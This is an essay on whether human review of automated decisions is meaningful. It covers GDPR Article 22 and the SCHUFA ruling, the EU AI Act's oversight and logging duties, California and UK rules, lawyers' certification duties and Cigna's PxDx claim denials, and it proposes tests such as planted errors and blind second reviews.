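Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve".

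The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, made that way out much narrower. The CJEU is the EU's highest court, and SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, the company told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the decisions.

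Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it was already an automated decision.

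Under this reasoning, the decision came before the bank's refusal, so the court did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at the file.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant. The bank would have to, but it generally lacks the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the same score might not have counted as a decision. A scoring company's legal duties can therefore depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may know little about.

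### The approved loan refusal

Suppose the bank buys its recommendations from an outside company, and its officers confirm 990 of every 1,000 refusals that the system recommends. That looks very much like "almost all cases". Adding "You are responsible for this decision" to the screen would help the bank only if the message led officers to follow the recommendation less often.

The law is less clear if the bank built the system itself. SCHUFA involved three parties, and the worry about missing explanations is weaker when the same bank runs the system and refuses the loan. A court might still apply the broad reading of "decision", but if it didn't, it would have to ask whether the officer played a real part in the refusal. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board and the UK regulator, as the ICO summarised it, says reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation and need the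 "authority and competence" to go against it.

A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because careful officers would also agree with a good system most of the time. The bank could test the recommendation's influence by giving officers a sample of 100 such files without it. If they refused 95 loans without the recommendation and 99 with it, the recommendation probably made little difference. If they refused only 60 without it, the recommendation changed the result for about 39 applicants, and the bank could hardly deny its determining role. But the judgment sets no threshold and does not mention a comparison of this kind, so even the first result might not protect the bank.

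If Article 22 does apply, the bank may use the automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the applicant has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Under the European guidance quoted by the ICO, the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", so an officer who can only confirm refusals does not qualify.

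Uber's dispute with the Dutch data protection authority shows how policy and practice can differ. In August 2026, the authority fined the company €824,990,000 for suspending or deactivating drivers automatically. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal and that the company says its policies include human reviews. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber also denied ever automating permanent deactivations.

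A policy that promises a review does not show that anyone carried one out. The Dutch finding concerned decisions with no human involvement, so it does not show how much involvement would have been enough. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which comments on the case, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

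Under the EU AI Act, a company keeps its oversight duties even if it adds a human reviewer. The National Law Review notes that an AI system used in employment may be high-risk under the Act even when a human formally makes the final decision. Annex III, which lists the Act's high-risk uses, also includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank's system would therefore be high-risk whether or not Ms Patel approved its recommendations.

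Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that reviewers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. The provider must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The provider may therefore meet its duty by including a "Reject" button while the bank fails in its own, for example by allowing only a branch manager to press it.

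Awareness of automation bias is reasonable to require but unlikely to be enough. Students in Skitka's crew study still followed many faulty directives after the experimenters had explained the bias to them. The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately. Separate verification is important because the pairs in the crew study made about as many errors as students working alone.

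Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer needs, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias. Its example is Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets to the Israeli military. The military's analysts reportedly sometimes spent only a few seconds on an approval. The paper argues that if they had no time to verify targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. Training Ms Patel to recognise automation bias would also do little if the bank gave her 20 seconds per file.

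The Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article on the same site. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

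### What California and the UK count as involvement

California has written its test for real involvement into the definition of automated decision-making technology. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains, the rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". For a reviewer's involvement to count, she must:

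- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Kegler Brown explains that if any of the three requirements is missing, the law treats the decision as made without human involvement, even if somebody signed it.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. That was close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism, and its board adopted the rules on 24 July, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The National Law Review reports that businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

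In California, a recruiter is a better example than a loan officer, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks collect for consumer loans. Littler, an employment law firm, says that employers can take a tool out of these rules entirely by meaningfully involving people in the decisions.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses a shorter test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases count.

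The ICO has tried to fill that gap with draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives a list of criteria, which the ICO says is not exhaustive.

| What the reviewer needs | California's regulations | The ICO's draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
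| Information | Analyses the output and any other relevant information | Takes into account the data and factors behind the decision |
| Power | Can make or change the decision based on that analysis | Can influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it |
| Timing | Not stated separately | Acts before the decision takes effect, while she can still change it |
| Coverage | Not stated separately | Does this for every decision, since spot checks are not enough |

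The difference between the rows on information could matter. Suppose an applicant encloses a letter about a pay rise, but the system cannot read letters. California's wording clearly covers the letter if it is relevant. The ICO's wording refers to the data on which the decision was based, which a reviewer could take to mean only the data the system used. She would still be wise to read the letter, because the ICO's list is open-ended and the ICO wants her involvement to have a real effect on the outcome.

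The ICO's example of real involvement is a manager who reviews the data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. Re-examining a random tenth of files is a good way for a bank to find careless approvals, but it does not make the other nine-tenths human decisions. Whether those are human decisions depends on what the first officer did.

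This guidance is still provisional. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the UK's new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called its guidance on the subject "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due before 2027.

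### What the applicant gains or loses

The same approval can have different legal consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, a solely automated refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now allows most solely automated decisions if the applicant can learn about them, respond to them, obtain human intervention and contest them, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO describes this change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

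These safeguards no longer apply once a human has been meaningfully involved. Suppose Ms Patel has ten minutes and the full file, but overlooks the misread payslip and refuses the loan. Under the UK rules, the refusal is probably a human decision, so the applicant loses the specific right to have a person reconsider it, which she would have had if the system had refused the loan on its own. She can still ask the bank to correct inaccurate data.

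For the UK's intelligence services, the Act makes it much easier for a decision to count as human. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" it. Giving someone an accept button and a reject button might therefore be enough, even if that person doesn't read what they are deciding on. The rule for banks is stricter because it includes the word "meaningful", which makes having the opportunity only part of the test.

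### What a lawyer's signature covers

Lawyers were signing other people's work long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports her legal claims. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

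*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) became the best-known test of this rule. A New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and included court decisions it had invented in a brief. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without checking the citations. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". He also held it against the lawyers that they kept defending the cases after their opponents could not find them.

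LoDuca's signature made him responsible for an inquiry he had not made. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court said this inquiry requires lawyers, at a minimum, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming applied this duty to three lawyers whose signatures appeared on the same filing. All three had breached the duty, but the judge did not treat them as equally to blame. He fined the lawyer who had used AI to draft the filing $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined the other two, who had not read it, $1,000 each.

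Some judges responded to *Mata* by requiring a separate certificate. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify at the start of a case that they would not use generative AI for their filings, or that any AI-drafted language would be "checked for accuracy, using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a human being". The certificate created little new responsibility, since Rule 11 already covered false citations. But unlike a general signature, it specified that a human had to check the text and which sources they had to use.

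Its weakness is that lawyers signed it before they had written most of their filings, so it was a promise to check and could not confirm that anyone had checked a particular brief. The court in *Park* thought licensed lawyers did not need a special AI rule to know that their submissions must be accurate. They do have that duty, but a reminder may still help a lawyer who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

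Courts can fairly be strict about citations because a lawyer can look one up in minutes, whereas a loan officer without access to payslips cannot check an income figure.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off line

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, end each proposed change with "Signed-off-by" and their name. The line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text in which a contributor who wrote the code certifies that "I have the right to submit it under the open source license" that applies. The sign-off is therefore mainly about where the code came from and does not certify that the code works.

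The project's guidance on AI coding assistants says that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally make the certification. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, ensure that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool, so readers can see that it helped without thinking it is responsible for the code.

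The kernel also has a "Reviewed-by" line. Reviewers who add it state that they have carried out a technical review of the change and believe it is worthwhile, but they expressly do not guarantee that it will work in every situation.

| Statement | Key words | What the signer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's signature under Rule 11 | "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" | Having checked the filing's legal and factual basis properly |
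| Judge Starr's certificate | "checked for accuracy [...] by a human being" | Keeping a promise to verify AI-drafted text |
| Signed-off-by | "I have the right to submit it" | The code's origin and licence |
| Reviewed-by | "technical review" | Having examined the change and judged it worthwhile |
| The loan officer's attestation | "I have reviewed this application and confirm the decision" | Unclear, because the bank has not said what a review includes |

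The kernel's approach also has a weakness. A contributor can read and test AI-generated code, but she may have no practical way to know whether the model reproduced a passage from somebody else's program. The guidance still makes her responsible for the licence, which at least gives the project a person to contact if a dispute arises.

A bank could record in separate statements that the AI recommended refusing a loan, that the officer compared the income figure with the payslip, and that she had authority to approve the loan. Each statement would be true or false on its own, and an officer who had not opened the payslip could leave the second one blank.

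### Oversight that nobody can carry out

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system or deciding not to use it. Green says this creates "a false sense of security" and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

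The flight experiments support his first point by showing that people can meet the formal conditions for oversight without exercising much of it. The students in Skitka's first study would have met California's requirements on understanding and authority, yet they followed most of the aid's faulty directives.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar criticism of recent US policy, warning that review can become "procedural theater". He reports that in his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this happens in a loan office, an officer who passes a competence test in her first week may be a poor safeguard by the end of the year.

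One reply to Green is that the newer legal tests target this pretence. Under SCHUFA, a score can count as an automated decision even if an employee follows it, and the ICO does not accept rubber-stamping as human review. If the reviewer's involvement is only nominal, the bank can lose the legal benefit it hoped to gain from her. A second reply is that applicants need a reviewer for more than catching errors. They also need someone who will listen to them and can reverse a refusal, even if that person rarely spots a mistake without their help.

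The second reply seems right, but it is a better argument for a right to contest decisions than for a routine click on every file. The first depends on someone discovering that the human involvement was nominal. California's three-part test and the ICO's draft list also omit the most direct question, whether reviewers in that job catch wrong recommendations. A company has a reason not to check, since California and the UK lift their duties on automated decisions if the involvement is real.

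Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. A private bank is unlikely to put its loan system to a public vote, but it could produce evidence that its oversight works. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether users can detect a system's failures after repeated exposure.

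The bank could mix 50 old applications with known errors into a training exercise run at officers' normal working pace, and repeat it after six months. If officers caught only ten of the 50 errors, the bank would have to give them more time, improve the system or stop describing their approval as a safeguard.

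## What should a decision log record, and what can it prove?

A decision log should record enough for a stranger to work out what the reviewer saw, what she did and what she could have done instead. It can be good evidence of what happened on the screen and, with some precautions, of whether anyone has altered the record since. It is poor evidence of how carefully she thought. A bank needs tests in addition to an ordinary log to find out whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

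### One refusal, field by field

Suppose a loan applicant has two jobs and uploads a payslip from each, for £1,900 and £900 a month. The bank's AI system reads only the £1,900 payslip and recommends refusing the loan. Ms Patel, the loan officer, uses a screen that asks for her own view before it shows the recommendation. A useful log entry might contain these fields.

| Field | Example entry | Later question it helps to answer |
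|---|---|---|
| Model version | Credit model 4.2, payslip reader 1.8 | Which system gave the advice, and can anyone run it again? |
| Inputs | Monthly income £1,900, from the March payslip | Did the system have the right facts? |
| Recommendation and confidence | Refuse, 83% | What did the system advise, and how strongly? |
| Wording shown | "You are responsible for this decision"; button "Confirm refusal" | What did the bank tell the officer about her part? |
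| Pages opened | Summary and credit history; payslips not opened | What evidence did she look at? |
| Judgement before the advice | Approve, 14:03:10 | Did the advice change her answer? |
| Decision | Refuse, 14:03:20 | What did she decide, and when? |
| Reason | "Income too low", chosen from a list | How did she justify the refusal? |
| Time taken | 75 seconds in total, 9 of them after the advice appeared | Did she have time to check the advice? |
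| Reviewer and authority | R. Patel, may approve loans up to £15,000 | Could she have approved this loan? |

If the applicant complains, an investigator can compare the recorded income with the payslips and find the missing £900. He can also see that Ms Patel first chose "Approve", switched nine seconds after the advice appeared, and never opened the payslips. He could not have learned any of this from an entry that read only "Refused by R. Patel after review".

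A logged figure such as "83%" is useless unless the bank also records what it measures, since it could be the chance that the applicant will default or the chance that the recommendation is right. Recording the model version helps only if the bank keeps old versions. Even then, a language model can produce different answers to the same input, so the bank should store the answer itself.

The log should record the exact wording on the screen because banks change their screens. If the bank replaced "Accept recommendation" with "You are responsible for this decision" in June, it would need to know which wording each officer had seen to compare their work before and after the change.

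The software can record most of these fields automatically, but Ms Patel has to enter her first judgement and her reason herself. She could enter "Approve" as her first judgement on every file just to reach the recommendation sooner. The automatic fields can also mislead, because she may open a payslip without reading it, and ten minutes on a file may include an unrelated phone call.

### Detecting later changes

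If a manager changes "payslips not opened" to "payslips opened" after the complaint arrives, chained hashes can expose the edit. A hash function turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

In a chained log, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function, the first three are:

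h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If the manager edits entry 2, it no longer matches h₂. He can replace h₂, but then h₃ and every later fingerprint will be wrong.

A manager who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints in moments. The bank should send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside his control, such as an external auditor, perhaps every night. The auditor can't read any applicant's details from it, but a rewritten log will not produce the fingerprint she holds. She would still miss a change to a new entry if it was made before the bank sent that night's fingerprint. She would also miss a decision that the software never logged, unless she could compare the log with a separate list of applications.

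None of this proves that an entry was true when the software recorded it. If Ms Patel ticks "I have checked the payslip" without opening it, the chain protects her false statement as well as it would a true one. It also preserves a wrong time from a faulty clock, or an entry made by a colleague using her login. To test an entry, the investigator needs a second record that someone else controls, such as the document server's list of who opened the payslip. If the two records match, they are better evidence than a single record with perfect hashes.

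### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-known dispute over reviewers' timings, which doesn't involve tampering, concerns PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on it in 2023. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna automatically pays claims where the two match and sends the rest to medical directors, doctors it employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

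According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. At one minute per claim, she would have needed about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in two months.

The average could include a few careful reviews, but not many. Even if the doctors had spent no time on nine claims in ten, they would have averaged only 12 seconds on each of the others. The timings are therefore strong evidence that the doctors did not study patients' records, even though every denial had a doctor's electronic signature.

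They are much weaker evidence of how many denials were wrong. One clearly wrong denial was Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. The medical director with the 121,000 denials signed the letter, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. But checking only whether two codes match doesn't take long, and many of the other denials may have followed Cigna's coverage policy correctly.

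Cigna (2023) called the media's portrayal inaccurate and said PxDx had sped up payments to doctors for relatively cheap procedures. It said the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that the process involves no algorithms or AI. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) adds that, by Cigna's account, a doctor receives at most 50 claims at a time, for individual review.

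The 94% doesn't answer the criticism, because it describes the claims that no doctor needed to see. The limit of 50 is a weak answer too, since at 1.2 seconds each a doctor would finish the batch in a minute. Software that matches codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but that label matters less than whether a doctor made the decision. Cigna could reasonably argue that a simple coverage rule doesn't need a doctor, but that argument is harder to make if the company has told patients that a doctor will decide.

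### What the lawsuit has and has not settled

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of the case to continue. The patients said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did use the system. The judge held that this promise doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

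The judge was ruling on whether the complaint described a valid claim, so he had to assume its allegations were true. He rejected the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because the patients had not identified specific enough terms in their plans. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking benefits law.

A Cigna medical officer declared that anyone whose claim was denied through PxDx received a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the six patients. The patients argued that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not processed these three patients' claims. Those three therefore lost more of their case than the others. The absence of a record is good evidence only if the company always makes one, which is difficult for an outsider to check.

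By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar case was under way in Connecticut. On 30 October, the patients asked the California court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The court scheduled the trial for November 2027, so nobody has yet tested the timings at trial.

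### Why an override rate proves little

A company accused of rubber-stamping may point out that its reviewers sometimes override the system. Suppose the bank's officers handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and override 30. If each file has only two possible outcomes, that 3% override rate could mean anything from 30 errors corrected to 30 new ones introduced.

| How officers choose the files to override | Overrides | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong final decisions |
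|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| They check carefully and override only errors | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| They pick files at random | 30 | 1.5 on average | 28.5 on average | 77 on average |

Only 5% of the recommendations are wrong, so 30 random overrides will catch 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 errors on average, and about one time in five they will catch none. Officers who override at random also make more errors than officers who accept everything, because on average they leave 48.5 errors in place and add 28.5 of their own. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell them from the careful officers.

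The override rate does limit how many errors officers can have caught. If they override six recommendations in 1,000, they can't have caught more than six errors, however careful they were. If the auditor knows that about 50 recommendations were wrong, the rate shows that the officers accepted most of them. But the model entry has no field for whether the recommendation was wrong, because nobody knew that at the time.

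Appeals can't easily show how many decisions were wrong. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns an algorithm that predicts how many days of care a patient should need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong could be as low as 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was right, or 90%, if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

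### Planted errors

The bank can put files with deliberately wrong recommendations among an officer's ordinary work and count how many she catches, withdrawing each file before the decision reaches a real applicant. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The screener learns afterwards whether she spotted them.

If the bank plants 20 errors, an officer who catches 60% of errors, like the careful officers in the table, will find 12 on average. An officer who overrides 3% of files at random will find 0.6 on average and has only about a 2% chance of finding three or more. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to distinguish these two officers, even though their override rates are the same.

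The bank must also count how many right recommendations each officer overrides. Otherwise, someone who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

Twenty files are not enough for finer comparisons. An officer who catches 12 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%, so a bank shouldn't base her bonus on that score. The results are more useful when the bank pools them across many officers, for instance to compare a button labeled "Approve" with one labeled "Decide".

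Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. It is easy to notice an annual income of £19, but hard to notice that the system has ignored a payslip from a second job. The bank can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. If nobody there knows that the system misreads payslips from people with two jobs, nobody will plant that mistake.

Officers will probably find out that the bank plants errors, and telling them at the start is fairer. If they then check more files in case one is a test, applicants benefit. The score will overstate how well officers would check without the programme, but this matters little as long as the programme continues.

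### Blind second reviews

A second officer can find errors that nobody thought to plant. She decides the same case from the original documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If she saw them, she might just agree, and her approval would add little. If the two officers disagree, an experienced colleague can settle the case.

The bank should start with the 30 overrides because there are so few of them. Assuming for simplicity that the second officers always decide correctly, they will agree with all 30 overrides if the original officers were careful, but with only one or two if the overrides were random. Thirty extra reviews would almost certainly distinguish the two groups of officers in the table.

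To find missed errors, the bank also has to check the 970 accepted recommendations. The careful officers let through 20 errors, or about 2%, and the random ones let through 48.5, or 5%. A sample of 100 accepted files would contain about two errors for the careful officers and five for the random ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of 500 would contain about ten and 25, which is a much clearer difference but requires 500 reviews.

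A second officer can make mistakes too. A forged payslip could easily deceive both officers, and their agreement would then look like proof that the decision was right. Planted errors avoid this problem because the bank knows the right answer in advance. A bank that can afford both methods should use both.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties, which for credit scoring begin in December 2027, cover much less than the model entry. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor the system in use.

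For most high-risk systems, the article gives no list of fields. The AAI Institute notes that the Act has no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must contain at least:

- when each use of the system began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
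- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item is the only one in the article that requires a human's name, and it doesn't apply to loans. The article doesn't expressly require the bank's log to show whether Ms Patel opened the payslips. A bank could argue that logging the system's inputs, outputs and faults was enough. Regulators might disagree, since monitoring a system in use could well include monitoring how people use it.

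Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use a system. Financial institutions must instead keep the logs with the documents that EU financial services law requires them to keep, so the period for the loan office may depend on those rules.

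Six months can be far too short a time to keep a log. Cigna denied a claim by Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining plaintiffs, in February 2018. He says he learned from ProPublica's reporting five years later that the company was using PxDx to review claims. If Cigna had deleted its log after six months, the log would have been gone for more than four years by then. Keeping every entry forever is a poor alternative, because each one contains an applicant's income and an employee's movements. A bank could keep the full entry for as long as the applicant can bring a legal claim, and after that keep only figures that don't identify anyone.

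The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often rely on an organisational chart to document human oversight. It says the evidence should instead include the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard still in draft in 2025, proposes common requirements for logging events in AI systems. A common format would let an auditor compare two banks' logs, but it would not ensure that reviewers record their real reasons.

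### Does being logged change behaviour?

Logging could make Ms Patel more careful if she thinks someone will read the entry and ask about it. The experiments on responsibility wording can't show this. Kupfer and colleagues, for example, recorded every participant's clicks, so they had no unlogged group for comparison.

Wilkins's experiment with an announced interview came closest to a direct test. But an interview is much more than a log, so the result is weak evidence about whether a log alone would make a loan officer open a payslip.

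Research on electronic monitoring at work gives little reason to expect that a decision log will improve performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was more transparent and less invasive. The analysis covered many kinds of work, so checking AI advice could be an exception.

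How an employer uses a decision log probably matters more than whether it keeps one. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. That scorecard gave them no reason to slow down, but one that counted how many planted errors they caught might have.

When a bank introduces a new log, it could test it by recording which documents officers open in a random half of its branches, telling the officers there, and carrying out blind second reviews in all branches. If officers in the logged branches opened more payslips than those elsewhere but caught no more errors, they would have learned to open documents for the record without checking applications any better.

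### Watching the staff

A log that can protect an applicant can also be used to monitor the employee minute by minute. The model entry records every page Ms Patel opened and every pause she took. A manager could use the time field to set a speed target, which would leave her less time to check files. If the manager set a minimum time instead, she could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

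The bank could limit this by letting only an investigator with a specific complaint see the full entry, while managers see only team totals. That would make it harder to find one careless officer, but planted errors would be a better way to do that anyway.

Logs also encourage people to write stock reasons. The investigator can catch some of these by comparing them with the automatic fields. For example, a decision-maker who never opened a payslip can't have checked an income figure against it. Stock reasons are harder to catch if the AI system drafts them, because the log will then contain a fluent explanation that fits the file but that the decision-maker may never have considered.

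### Who is missing from the log

A log that records only reviewers' actions can turn Ms Patel into a moral crumple zone, just as an approval line can, because it leaves out the people who bought the system, chose its threshold or set her quota.

The most revealing documents in the Cigna case recorded a policy choice rather than individual decisions. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to ProPublica, a company presentation estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. It also acknowledged "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Someone who examined only the later denials would find a doctor's signature on each, but no record of the decision to add the test, which had led to them all.

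Pressure on reviewers can be just as hard to see. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the care algorithm, set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days it projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If a log showed that staff nearly always agreed with the algorithm, an auditor who did not know about the target could mistake their agreement for confidence in the algorithm.

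In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021) take a broader approach from administrative law, under which courts review how officials reached a decision as well as what they decided. They treat automated decision-making as a process that begins before anyone builds a model and continues after the decision. An organisation should therefore keep suitable records at each stage: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards. They argue that an explanation of the model alone leaves out much of what a regulator needs to know.

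For the loan office, the commissioning record would name the manager who bought the system and list the errors he knew about. The model-building record would show whether the developers had tested the system on people with two jobs. Keeping these records takes effort and may embarrass the senior people who decide what the bank records, so a regulator may have to require it.

The bank could start by adding to Ms Patel's entry the number of files she had to finish that day and the name of the person who set that number. If an investigator later found 30 wrongful refusals under her name, he would also see that she had 20 seconds for each file and know whom to ask about it.
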